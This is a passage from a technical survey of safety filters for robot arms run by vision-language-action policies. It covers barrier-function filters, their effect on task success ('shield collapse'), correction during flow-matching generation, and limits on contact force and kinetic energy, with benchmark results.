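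Tracking hazards more often hardly reduced collisions. The collision rate stayed between 22.76% and 24.84% when the tracker ran at intervals from every step to every 20 steps, and rose to 28.37% only when it ran every 40 steps, or once every two seconds. At 50 mm/s, a hazard moves 12.5 mm between updates at the chosen rate, and the missing velocity term adds at most another 5 mm with a gain of 10. Both figures are small compared with the tracker's position error of about 49 mm, so for hazards this slow, more accurate tracking would help more than more frequent tracking.

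The proof behind the filter assumes a fixed hazard, exact shapes, a safe start and a quadratic program that is checked continuously and always has a solution. The working system estimates the shape from images, holds each command for 50 ms, approximates the motion of the links and moves the hazard's ellipsoid in jumps. If the program has no solution, the filter logs the event and sends the policy's nominal command unchanged, whereas KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Agarwal therefore treats the drop in collisions as an empirical result and doesn't claim a guarantee for moving hazards.

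### One safety function for the whole scene

The filters so far need a separate constraint for each pair of shapes, and an ellipsoid fits many objects badly. VLPSA, the system by Wilkinson and colleagues that works from a map of occupied space, computes a single function $h$ for everything in the scene. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks each as free or occupied, and solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

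$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z^2} = f, \qquad f < 0$$

with $h = 0$ on every obstacle surface. The same equation describes the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls are kept at zero degrees. The temperature is positive everywhere inside, falls to zero at the walls and varies smoothly in between, whatever the shape of the room.

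The smoothness is the reason for not using the plain distance to the nearest obstacle. Halfway between two walls, the nearest wall changes from one side to the other and the distance has a kink, so it has no definite slope there for the quadratic program to use. With constant $f$ and two parallel walls a distance $L$ apart, the solution of Poisson's equation is proportional to $s(L - s)$, where $s$ is the distance to one wall. The barrier condition then limits the speed toward that wall to

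$$\alpha s\,\frac{L-s}{L-2s}$$

for a point in the nearer half of the gap. In a gap of 20 cm, at 2 cm from the wall and with a gain of 2, this is 0.045 m/s, close to the 0.04 m/s that a distance barrier allows. The limit disappears at the midpoint.

The arm is a continuous surface, but the filter can check only finitely many points on it. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026), the paper on which VLPSA builds, chooses sample points so that every point on the arm's surface is less than $\varepsilon$ from a sample, and enlarges all obstacles by $\varepsilon$. If every sample stays outside the enlarged obstacles, it is at least $\varepsilon$ from the real ones, so no point on the surface can reach them.

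A larger $\varepsilon$ requires fewer samples but leaves the arm less free space. With $\varepsilon$ at 10 cm, 30 samples cover a Franka arm, but every obstacle grows by 10 cm in all directions. At 5 cm, the arm needs 121 samples. At 20 cm or more, the quadratic program sometimes had no solution in the restricted workspace. VLPSA uses 2 cm and several hundred samples, and its quadratic program still takes less than 2 ms to solve.

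Updating the map is the slower part. On a desktop graphics card, solving Poisson's equation with 1 cm cells throughout a cube 2.4 m wide took 92 ms, and the whole update took 262 ms. VLPSA therefore uses 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task, which cuts the update to 8.5 ms. Solving the equation on each grid gives a safety function, and VLPSA uses the larger of the two values at each sample point. Using the larger value doesn't make an occupied place look free, because the coarse map marks a cell as occupied if any part of it is.

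VLPSA also filters a different kind of command, an action chunk that it treats as a path for the hand to follow. It chooses all seven joint velocities itself, subject to the barrier conditions, so unlike Agarwal's filter, it doesn't have to predict how the elbow will move. It still relies on the low-level controller to produce those velocities.

### When the robot picks something up

Once the gripper closes on an object, the object can hit things as well. VLPSA places sample points on a volume that encloses the object and moves them with the hand. Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO with and without this step:

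| Filter | Collision-free | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS, given the obstacle's true name | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

When VLPSA did not account for the held object, it was hardly safer than AEGIS, although it guards the whole arm and every obstacle in the scene. When it did, collisions fell to about a third of those under AEGIS, but safe success was no higher overall because VLPSA prevented more tasks from finishing. Safe success depended heavily on the task. On the long tasks, it was 50.2% with VLPSA and 26.0% with AEGIS, but in the Goal suite it was 53.2% with VLPSA and 76.8% with AEGIS.

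The guarantee does not cover the moment of the grasp. An object on a table is touching the table, so the enlarged robot starts outside its safe set. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on the barrier condition to move it back inside, since the condition forces $h$ to rise whenever $h$ is negative. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and states that its proof holds before and after the grasp, but that a position that is safe for an empty hand may be unsafe once the hand holds a long object.

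The WBAG filter represents each link, the held object and every obstacle by a smooth approximation of its distance function. It combines the distances from all guarded parts to an obstacle into one value that is never larger than the smallest of them, so each obstacle adds just one constraint. After a grasp, it uses new camera images to correct for any shift of the object in the gripper. On SafeLIBERO, 97.38% of episodes had no collisions with objects not involved in the task, and safe success was 59.38%. This collision check is broader than the benchmark's own, which covers only one designated obstacle, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for VLPSA. WBAG reconstructs the obstacles only once, at the start, so it would not track any that moved.

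VLPSA does follow moving hazards. In a physical test, a Franka arm put a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The smallest value of $h$ stayed positive, and the robot resumed the task when the way was clear. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supplied the map. This demonstration gives no failure rate, but it shows the whole system, from sensors to joints, working on a real arm.

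The test also required the software to remove the arm from the map. Otherwise, the robot would detect its forearm as an obstacle and try to move away from it. VLPSA discards measurements close to the arm, with 2 cm added for sensor error, and does the same around the held object. An obstacle inside this zone at the start could therefore disappear from the map.

### Filtering torques

All of these filters assume that a lower-level controller carries out the corrected motion. Morton and Pavone (2025) argue in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* that this assumption fails in fast motion, when the motors can't deliver the required torque, and can't be made with a compliant controller. Their method, OSCBF, computes the nominal torques for the desired hand motion and then filters them. It uses a model of the arm's mass and the two-step barrier for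 commands that act on acceleration.

To find the safe command closest to the original, OSCBF penalizes changes in the hand's acceleration and in the remaining motion of the joints separately, so the designer can decide which to prioritize. A filter that minimized the change in joint torques could push the hand far off its path with a small correction, and one that considered only the hand could let the elbow drift.

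Morton and Pavone cover a Franka arm with 21 spheres. In simulation, their controller enforced 168 constraints at once, including joint limits and collisions, and ran at 1.9 kHz with the full model of the arm's dynamics. This is fast enough for torque control, which usually runs at 1 kHz. When constraints conflict, Morton and Pavone recommend letting the solver violate some of them, subject to a large penalty. The solver then always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe.

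In Agarwal's comparison, OSCBF had clearly more collisions than the filter with five ellipsoids, and the gap was even wider on the static benchmark, at 66.88% against 27.00%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering torques, because the two methods also used different shapes for the robot. OSCBF's spheres don't reach the open fingertips, while the ellipsoids enclose the gripper with a margin. When Agarwal enclosed the hazard in a larger sphere, OSCBF's collisions in the 300 mm condition fell from 31.73% to 25.80%, which was no longer significantly different from the five-ellipsoid filter's 22.44%. The size of the shapes seems to have mattered more than the level at which the filter worked.

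### What delay costs

A hazard keeps moving while the software computes. The distances below are for a hazard moving straight toward the arm, and they exclude camera and motor delays.

| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 0.05 m/s | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map update in VLPSA's physical test (40 Hz) | 25 ms | 1 mm | 13 mm |
| One complete step of KNOWS | 49 ms | 2 mm | 25 mm |
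| One call to π0.5 on Agarwal's laptop | 177 ms | 9 mm | 89 mm |
| Interval between Agarwal's tracking updates | 250 ms | 13 mm | 125 mm |
| Detecting the hazard again on the same laptop | 458 ms | 23 mm | 229 mm |

At the speed in Agarwal's benchmark, most of these distances fit within an ordinary margin. A person's hand can easily move ten times as fast, and at that speed only the fastest loops keep the distance within the margin. Agarwal's quadratic program for five ellipsoids adds only about 2 ms.

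The policy call can delay the robot's response to a moving hazard, even though it isn't part of the filter. If the robot waits for the policy at the end of each chunk, the filter has no new command to correct for 177 ms, and an arm in the hazard's way may stay there. Agarwal had already cut the call from 343 ms by removing unused inputs and halving the number of refinement steps. VLPSA avoids the wait by running its filter separately from the policy at 150 Hz, so the arm can retreat while the policy computes the next chunk.

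Running the filter on a remote computer adds network delay. *Where to Put Safety?* (2026) compares remote and local filters on a simulated arm. With a remote predictive filter, the number of unsafe runs rose from 4 to 18 as the delay increased. A barrier filter next to the motors intervened much later and more abruptly, and let the arm come about a hundred times closer to the edge of the safe set. Every run was safe when the predictive filter made early corrections and the barrier filter made the final check.

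## Keeping the robot able to finish its task after a correction

A safety filter can prevent every collision and still make the robot fail its task, even if the robot never stalls directly in front of an obstacle. People usually record demonstrations without a filter, so a correction can move the arm to positions that appear in none of them, where the policy's commands are less reliable. The filter thus causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

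### How small corrections add up

A CBF-QP makes the smallest safe change to each command, but it doesn't limit the sum of the changes. Suppose the policy commands 15 mm of forward motion 20 times a second, and the filter adds 2 mm to the left each time to clear a glass. After two seconds, the hand is 8 cm to the left of where the policy's commands would have taken it. The filter allows this drift because it measures each change from the command that the policy issues at the current position and never compares the whole motion with the original one.

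The policy then has to continue from a position 8 cm off its usual path. If the gripper moved straight to the dish in every demonstration, the training data contain no images of it approaching from this side. The policy may close the gripper too early or reach for the wrong object. Each bad command can move the gripper farther from the demonstrated positions, so the next command is likely to be worse.

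Action chunks add another error, because the policy computes a whole chunk before the filter changes any of it. Suppose the filter shifts the second command by 1 cm. If the commands are displacements, the remaining ones move the hand along a parallel path, and the gripper closes 1 cm from the rim of the dish. If they are target positions, they pull the hand back toward the original path and the glass, so the filter has to correct the motion again.

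Filtering can also raise task success. AEGIS raised the average success rate on SafeLIBERO by keeping obstacles from falling into the robot's way. Filtering doesn't bring this benefit when the robot can finish the task despite hitting something.

### Demonstrating more than one path

Huang and colleagues measured the damage on a physical Franka arm. They placed an obstacle on the direct path in two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. Every version of a policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task, of which 50 were the same for all versions. The other 150 differed:

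- Direct demonstrations, with an obstacle in the scene but not in the way.
- Varied paths, such as curves and detours to the left or right, with no obstacle blocking the way.
- Several ways round an obstacle that did block the path: above it, to its left and to its right.

Each cell in the table shows task success over 20 attempts. No policy hit the obstacle with the filter on, whereas the policies trained on direct demonstrations hit it in every attempt without the filter.

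| Policy and task | Direct demonstrations, no filter | Direct demonstrations, filter | Varied paths, filter | Ways round an obstacle, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With π0.5 and direct demonstrations, the filter made the robot safe, but the robot rarely finished its task. Successes fell from six to one on the sponge task, which could be chance, and from nine to one on the drawer task, which is unlikely to be. GR00T N1.5 did better, with no drop on the sponge task, so the loss of successes depends on the policy as well as the filter.

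The improvement from better demonstrations is much too large to be chance, and it seems to come more from variety than quantity. With the total number of demonstrations fixed, success on the sponge task rose as Huang and colleagues increased the number of demonstrated routes round the obstacle from one to two and then three. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still succeeded in 50% of attempts after training on varied paths and 60% after training on routes round an obstacle.

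The benefit can also carry over between tasks. π0.5 was trained on 100 sponge-task demonstrations that went around an obstacle and 100 direct drawer-task demonstrations. It then closed the drawer in 65% of attempts, compared with 5% when trained on direct demonstrations alone.

A short argument explains why varied demonstrations should help. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, $p_{\text{new}}$ the distribution in the extra ones, and $p_{\text{filt}}$ the distribution of states the robot visits with the filter on. If a fraction $\beta$ of the training data is new, the distance between the mixture and the filtered states satisfies

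$$D(p_{\text{mix}}, p_{\text{filt}}) \le (1-\beta)\,D(p_0, p_{\text{filt}}) + \beta\,D(p_{\text{new}}, p_{\text{filt}})$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. If the new demonstrations are closer to the filtered states than the direct ones are, adding them brings the training data closer too. The proposition says nothing about task success, however. It also treats $p_{\text{filt}}$ as fixed, although retraining the policy changes which states the robot visits. And nobody can check the condition while recording, because $p_{\text{filt}}$ is still unknown. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proposition.

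Varied demonstrations don't replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues turned the filter off on the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of attempts after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around an obstacle. With obstacles that differed from those in training, the rates fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, none of these policies collided.

This remedy works only if people steer the robot through extra demonstrations and the task allows more than one path. If the robot can reach a dish only through a narrow opening in a shelf, the demonstrations can't vary much.

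### Slowing down without leaving the path

A filter can also avoid unfamiliar positions by changing only the robot's speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes PACS, a filter that works this way. It was built for diffusion policies, which generate commands by removing noise step by step, but it also works with VLA policies.

PACS turns each action chunk into a list of joint positions and computes the fastest smooth motion through them that respects the arm's limits. Then, up to 1,000 times a second, it plans a short move farther along this path, followed by a stop. It computes the space the arm could occupy during that motion and the space a nearby person could reach in the same time. If the two don't overlap, the arm moves on. Otherwise, the arm makes the last planned stop that passed the check. PACS is a predictive filter with a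 reachability check, but its fallback always stays on the intended path.

The size of the person's reachable space depends on the assumed top speed. If the arm needs 0.15 seconds to stop and a person's hand can move at 2 m/s, the hand could be anywhere within 30 cm of its measured position, plus the measurement error. The guarantee holds only if these limits are right.

Slowing down could itself be unfamiliar to the policy, since the demonstrations contain few pauses. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy camera images and joint angles but no velocities. The policy then receives almost the same input whether the arm has stopped halfway or is moving through that position at full speed.

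On a physical Franka arm, the policies had to sort blocks next to a person, take a block from a person's hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They completed about 80% of attempts with the PACS filter and 79% without it. The arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time without PACS, and there were no violations with it. On the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with PACS and 43% with a CBF filter. The CBF pushed the arm away from the person, often to positions from which the policy couldn't recover.

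The gap was wider in simulation. Römer and colleagues added a moving ball to three manipulation tasks and ran 100 attempts at each. Average success was 4% with the CBF and 72% with PACS. They describe this difference of 68 percentage points as up to 68% better task success. The 72% is for a version of PACS that permits gentle contact. The version that stops before any contact, which is closer to the CBF's rule, reached 69%.

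PACS also depends on filtering the whole chunk as one motion. A version that planned a separate motion for each command succeeded in 41% to 44% of attempts on average. Converting hand poses to joint positions also reduced the success rate, from 91% when the policy controlled the hand directly to 70% when it used PACS's joint-space motion with the safety checks off. Almost all of the loss in these simulations therefore came from the conversion rather than from braking.

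PACS can't steer the arm around an obstacle. If a carton stands on the path, the arm stops in front of it, and the policy will probably output much the same path again. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. An obstacle blocked the direct path in all of Huang and colleagues' tests, so a filter that only brakes would probably have prevented every success. PACS is better suited to hazards that move away by themselves, such as the hand of a person working at the same table.

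### Correcting the chunk while the policy generates it

Another approach is to correct the chunk before it is finished, so that the policy can adapt the rest of it. This is possible with flow matching, the method by which π0.5 generates its commands. The policy starts with a chunk of random numbers and refines it in several steps, ten in the version that English used. Without a safety constraint, one step is

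$$A' = A + \Delta\tau\; v_\theta(A, o)$$

where $A$ is the current draft of the chunk and $o$ contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. The network $v_\theta$ outputs a direction of change for every number in the draft. The step size $\Delta\tau$ is $-1/10$ because the procedure counts down from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished chunk).

English's method, constrained flow matching, adds a correction after each step. It first predicts where the draft would take the hand by adding up its commands:

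$$p_j = p_0 + \Delta t \sum_{k=1}^{j} a_k$$

Here $p_0$ is the hand's current position, $a_k$ is the velocity in command $k$, and $\Delta t$ is the time between commands. For each predicted position, the method computes $h_j$, the distance to the obstacle minus a margin of 1 cm. It then finds the smallest change $\delta$ to the whole draft that satisfies

$$h_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{j-1} \quad \text{for every command } j$$

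and passes $A' + \delta$ to the next refinement step. This is the barrier condition for motion in discrete steps. English sets $\gamma$ to 0.9, so one command may use up at most 90% of the remaining distance. At 20 Hz, this corresponds to a barrier gain of 18 per second.

Suppose the hand is 5 cm from the edge of the keep-out region, and the draft contains ten commands of 1 cm each, straight toward the hazard. A filter that handles one command at a time passes the first four unchanged. It then shortens the fifth to 9 mm and the sixth to 0.9 mm, so the hand brakes abruptly at the edge. The correction to the whole draft shortens every command by about 5 mm, so the hand slows down from the start, while it still has room to turn.

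In this head-on example, the correction can only slow the hand, as in a CBF-QP. Only the network can add a turn, as it refines the corrected draft in the remaining steps. If it has learned a path around the obstacle, it may change the draft to follow that path. With a filter applied after generation, the network can't respond to the correction until the next chunk.

The method had a 76.75% success rate on SafeLIBERO's long tasks, against 43.75% for AEGIS, which fits this explanation. In these tasks, the robot has to pass near the obstacle several times, so the effects of separate corrections can accumulate.

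The comparison favours English's method in two ways, though. The method received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in camera images. The episodes with English's method also seem to have had a longer time limit, which gives a robot more chances to finish. On one task in the Object suite they averaged 484 steps, although the benchmark normally stops such episodes after 300. English's method guards only the end effector, and it did worse than AEGIS on some tasks. In one, 46% of its episodes were free of collisions, compared with 78% for AEGIS.

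*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* reports a test of the same idea on a physical SO-101 arm with the policy π0. The method combines the barriers for a whole chunk into one smooth function and enforces it during generation. It can also limit joint speeds and penalize jerky motion in the same optimization. The keep-out regions were simple shapes, such as a plane above the table or a sphere. The results come from more than 150 trials:

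| Method | Trials without a violation | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 15% | 75% |
| CBF filter after generation | 68% | 68% |
| Barrier during generation | 100% | 77% |

The method kept the policy's success rate and removed all violations. The comparison with the ordinary filter may reflect a weak baseline, because that filter kept the arm out of a plane and a sphere only 68% of the time. These are among the easiest shapes for a CBF, and a well-tuned filter should have done far better. The method's proof covers the chunk as generated, so it applies to the arm's actual motion only if the arm follows the commands accurately.

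### Why a path can get stuck at the edge

Both methods build on earlier work with planners, which generate a list of positions (waypoints) for the robot to visit instead of a list of commands. The forerunner is Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, who put a barrier condition into each step of a diffusion model. They treat a waypoint as a point that moves while the model removes noise. If the model would move waypoint $k$ with velocity $v_k$, their method chooses the closest velocity $u_k$ that satisfies

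$$\nabla h(x_k)\cdot u_k \ge -\epsilon\,\big(h(x_k) - m\big)$$

where $x_k$ is the waypoint's position, $\epsilon$ plays the role of the barrier gain, and $m$ is a small positive margin. Time in this formula is progress through the denoising, and the robot doesn't move at all.

The margin $m$ is needed because the waypoints start as noise, so many begin inside an obstacle. With $m = 0$, such a waypoint would approach the obstacle's edge exponentially but never reach it. A large enough $m$ makes it cross the edge before the model's last step.

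Correcting each waypoint separately can leave a gap in the path. Suppose the path should pass above a round obstacle, but the initial noise has put waypoint 12 below it. The model pulls the waypoint up toward its neighbours, straight through the obstacle. The barrier removes the part of the motion that points into the obstacle, so the waypoint barely moves. When the denoising ends, waypoint 12 is still at the lower edge while waypoint 11 is above the obstacle. Every waypoint satisfies $h \ge 0$, but the robot can't move safely from one to the other. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap.

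In a maze with two obstacles, the basic method produced at least one trapped waypoint in every trial. Relaxing the condition early in the denoising and enforcing it fully only near the end lowered this to between 36% and 48% of trials, depending on the version.

Yang, Jang and Han (2026) argue in *SafeFlowMatcher* that the early drafts need no constraint because the robot never executes them. Their method first generates a rough path without constraints, usually in a single flow-matching step. It then refines this path with the barrier on and gradually reduces the network's influence so that the waypoints settle. Most waypoints are already on the correct side of an obstacle when the barrier starts to act.

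Across 100 trials in a similar maze, the rate of local traps was 0% with this method, compared with 12% to 100% for versions of flow matching with the barrier on from the start. The planner's score was the same as without safety constraints. On a simulated block-stacking task, where traps are less of a problem, the method scored 0.76, compared with 0.73 with the barrier on from the start, a difference too small to matter.

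A chunk of velocity commands can't have a gap of this kind, because each predicted position is the previous one plus a short motion. English's method can therefore correct even the early drafts without breaking the path. The chunk could still stop against the obstacle, as in the head-on stall. Correcting during generation makes that less likely only if the network has learned another route.

### Shield collapse

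Task success falls most when the target is close to the hazards. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested the AEGIS filter with π0.5 on VLA-Arena, a simulated benchmark. The robot had to pick up a piece of food and put it in a bowl or on a plate without disturbing nearby objects. On the harder version of the onion task, success fell from 81.3% without AEGIS to 1.3% with it. On the harder tomato task, it fell from 74.0% to 28.7%. Cui and colleagues call this drop in success "shield collapse".

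In one onion episode, the policy kept moving the gripper toward the onion while AEGIS kept pushing it away from the surrounding bottles. AEGIS corrected the commands continuously from step 40 to step 88, and the episode later timed out. The unfiltered policy caused almost no contact on this task, so AEGIS eliminated nearly all the successes while having few collisions to prevent.

Safety corrections don't always cause a large drop in task success. On the harder mango task, AEGIS cut the penalty for unwanted contact by about two thirds, while the success rate fell only from 89.3% to 88.0%.

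Better perception would not necessarily prevent task success from collapsing. Cui and colleagues also ran a CBF filter that got exact positions from the simulator, and success on the onion task was zero. On the mango task, success fell to 50.7% and the cost of contact nearly tripled. The software did not log individual corrections, so the team could only infer from the changed outcomes that the filter had been active.

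The size of the keep-out regions may explain part of this. The filter with exact positions adds 3 cm for the hand, 4 cm around each protected object and 2 cm of margin, for a total of 9 cm. If two bottles are less than 18 cm apart, their regions overlap, and the filter blocks the hand from reaching an onion between them.

### Training on the filter's corrections

Cui and colleagues' remedy, Failure-Bank, uses the filter as a teacher. The policy controls a simulated robot while a CBF computes a correction to each command, which the software stores but doesn't apply. After the episode, the software keeps the corrections that came well before the robot got dangerously close to an obstacle and discards the rest. If the episode failed, it keeps only the earliest corrections.

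The policy then trains on the stored commands by adjusting a small set of added weights. The software rejects the update if the policy's error on held-out data rises by more than 10%, or if its commands change too much. The updated policy runs without a filter, a depth camera or a model of the obstacles.

All the training episodes came from the easier mango task. The table shows averages over ten tasks, half of them from the harder level. The cost metric sums unwanted contact over an episode, excluding contact already present at the start.

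| Policy | Method | Task success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No filter | 66.0% | 47.8 |
| π0.5 | AEGIS | 49.1% | 29.0 |
| π0.5 | Failure-Bank | 74.5% | 30.8 |
| π0 | No filter | 47.5% | 10.6 |
| π0 | AEGIS | 44.9% | 6.3 |
| π0 | Failure-Bank | 54.4% | 8.1 |

With π0.5, Failure-Bank's cost was close to that of AEGIS, and it raised the success rate instead of lowering it. On the harder onion and tomato tasks, where AEGIS's success rate collapsed, Failure-Bank's was 82.7% and 84.9%.

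The filter's corrections explain only part of the improvement in task success. Just 709 of the 6,535 training examples contained a correction that changed the command. On the harder apple task, the full method raised success from 8.0% to 34.2%. When Cui and colleagues replaced the corrections with random ones of the same size, success still reached 20.0%, and with no corrections it reached 19.3%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from something else, perhaps further training on selected commands from the simulator. On the easier lemon task, the random corrections did better than the real ones, with 94% success against 83%.

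Letting the policy control the robot during data collection seems to matter. Cui and colleagues repeated 46 episodes with the filter's corrections switched on. The corrections turned five failures into successes and eight successes into failures. Those eight episodes supplied 88.9% of the failure records in the new data set, so most of its failure examples showed problems the filter had created. A policy trained on this data set failed the check on held-out data.

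*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends the opposite and trains each policy with the filter it will have when deployed. The recommendations differ because Failure-Bank trains its policy to imitate stored commands, so the policy can learn to copy bad episodes. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses reinforcement learning, in which an override that spoils the task lowers the reward, so the policy can learn to choose actions that the filter does not override. This directly addresses the conflict behind shield collapse, but it requires a reward and a great deal of trial and error, which are harder to provide for a large VLA policy than a few hundred demonstrations.

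Failure-Bank offers no guarantee, because nothing checks the policy's commands once training is over. It also hasn't been shown to help with moving obstacles. In 36 paired tests on two tasks that had them, the updated policy succeeded in six where the original had failed, and failed in three where the original had succeeded. The outcome was the same in the other 27, and a difference of six to three could easily be chance.

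## Limiting force and energy during contact

A designer can shrink a keep-out region until the gripper fits between two bottles, but no keep-out region works for wiping a plate, because the sponge must press on the plate the whole time. A region around the plate blocks the task, and without one nothing stops the robot from pressing hard enough to break the plate. Inserting a plug and pushing a box along a shelf pose the same problem. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a contact-rich task as one that needs sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. Simple pick-and-place doesn't qualify, because the contact between gripper and object stays fixed after the grasp.

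VLA policies are poorly suited to such tasks. According to *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026), policies such as π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT typically output positions and don't adapt to force. If the spring-like controller described earlier has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 5 cm below a tabletop makes the hand press on the table with almost 50 N. The safe set for these tasks must therefore limit force.

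### Why force is hard to filter

The obvious barrier is $h = F_{\max} - F$, where $F$ is the contact force and $F_{\max}$ is the highest force allowed. *Guarding Force* (2024) uses this function during contact and sets $h$ to zero otherwise.

To apply the barrier condition, the filter needs to predict how a command changes the force. If the surface behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, pressing into it at speed $v$ raises the force at the rate $kv$, so the condition becomes

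$$k v \le \alpha\,(F_{\max} - F)$$

With a force limit of 50 N and a gain of 10 per second, the hand can first touch a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m at up to 5 cm/s. For a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the maximum speed is 0.7 cm/s.

A robot rarely has an accurate value of the stiffness $k$ in advance. Suppose the filter runs at 20 Hz and assumes 10,000 N/m, but the surface's actual stiffness is 75,000 N/m. The filter allows 5 cm/s, the hand sinks in by 2.5 mm before the next check, and the force reaches 188 N. If the filter had used the correct stiffness, the force would have reached only 25 N.

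The barrier also doesn't limit the hand's speed before contact, because the force stays at zero as the hand approaches. After contact there is little time to react. The force of an impact peaks after a quarter of an oscillation, or $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{m/k}$. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, this is 31 milliseconds on the softer surface and 11 on the stiffer one, so a filter running at 20 Hz may get its first force reading after the peak. A filter running at 1 kHz gets about 11 readings before the peak on the stiffer surface, but the motors can do little in that time. If the hand arrives at 0.25 m/s, they would have to brake it at about 41 m/s², four times the acceleration of gravity, to keep the force below 50 N.

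If the stiffness is known, a designer can convert the force limit into a maximum depth, as *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does for a soft robot pressing on a deformable surface. The safe set then limits position again, and the filter can act before contact. On the surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a 50 N limit corresponds to a depth of 5 mm. On the stiffer one, the depth is 0.7 mm, so the filter would have to locate the surface to within a fraction of a millimetre, whereas Agarwal's camera pipeline had a median error of about 2 cm.

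Friction adds a further complication because the same command can have very different effects, depending on whether an object is in the air, sticking to a surface or sliding along it. Suppose a robot presses a sponge onto a dry plate with 10 N, and the coefficient of friction is 0.8. While the sponge sticks, the sideways force grows as the hand moves. At 8 N the sponge starts to slide, and the force then stays about the same however far the hand goes. If the plate is wet and the coefficient is 0.2, sliding begins at 2 N. Zhang and colleagues warn that a single smooth barrier often stops being valid when the contact switches between modes such as sticking and sliding.

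### Limiting energy before the impact

Another approach limits the arm's kinetic energy before contact so that the impact cannot cause a large force. A filter can compute this energy from the joint velocities and a model of the arm's mass, without a force sensor.

The spring estimate connects energy to force. Suppose an arm of effective mass $m$ hits a fixed surface at speed $v$. At the moment of deepest compression, the arm has stopped and all its kinetic energy is in the spring:

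$$\frac{1}{2} m v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

For a 4 kg mass and a 50 N force limit, a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m allows a contact speed of 0.25 m/s, or 0.125 J of kinetic energy. A stiffness of 75,000 N/m allows about 0.09 m/s, or 0.017 J. The permitted energy is $F_{\max}^2/2k$, where $k$ is the stiffness, so the designer still needs to estimate the stiffness, or at least the highest value the robot might meet.

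Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter on this idea and tested it on a real Franka arm. Their barrier is $h = K_{\max} - K$, where $K$ is the arm's total kinetic energy. Energy depends on velocity, so a torque command affects its rate of change directly and the filter doesn't need the two-step construction for acceleration commands. If nothing outside pushes on the arm, the barrier condition limits the power that the motors may add beyond what gravity requires:

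$$P \le \alpha\,(K_{\max} - K)$$

If the arm's energy is 0.10 J, the limit is 0.125 J, and the gain is 10 per second, the motors may add energy at up to 0.25 watts, falling to zero when the arm reaches the limit.

Limiting total energy is cautious because it also restricts motion that wouldn't contribute to the expected impact. In *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) limit only the energy of motion toward an expected contact, leaving sideways motion and retreat unrestricted. In a reaching test with a limit of 0.05 J, a Franka arm reached 0.56 m/s with this filter, 0.14 m/s with the limit on total energy, and 0.61 m/s without a filter.

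The gain in speed depends on choosing the right direction. With the directional filter, the arm's total energy rose to about 1.56 J, more than 30 times the limit, so a hand in an unexpected place would have little protection. Zanella and colleagues set the direction manually in every experiment, but a household robot would have to estimate it from images.

### What the spring estimate leaves out

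The formula uses the arm's effective mass at the point of contact, which depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. ISO/TS 15066, the standard for robots working near people, estimates this mass as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. For a Franka arm without a gripper, this gives 5.5 kg, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They find that the rule is usually too cautious but underestimates the mass in some poses.

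The estimate also assumes that the surface can't move. If the robot hits a body part that can recoil, some of the energy goes into moving it, and the mass in the formula becomes $m\,m_H/(m + m_H)$, where $m_H$ is the effective mass of the body part. The standard assigns 2 kg to a forearm, which raises the speed limit by 73% for a 4 kg robot arm. A designer can rely on the higher limit only if nothing behind the person could trap the forearm.

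Injury depends on pressure as well as force. A force of 50 N may be harmless when spread over a flat, palm-sized pad but could pierce the skin when applied through the tip of a fork. If the limit is on pressure, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so the permitted speed can change as soon as the robot picks something up.

The most serious omission is the controller, which keeps pushing after impact. Suppose it pushes with a steady force $P$ while the surface compresses. The spring then has to absorb the work done by this force as well as the kinetic energy, and the peak becomes

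$$F = P + \sqrt{P^2 + v^2 m k}$$

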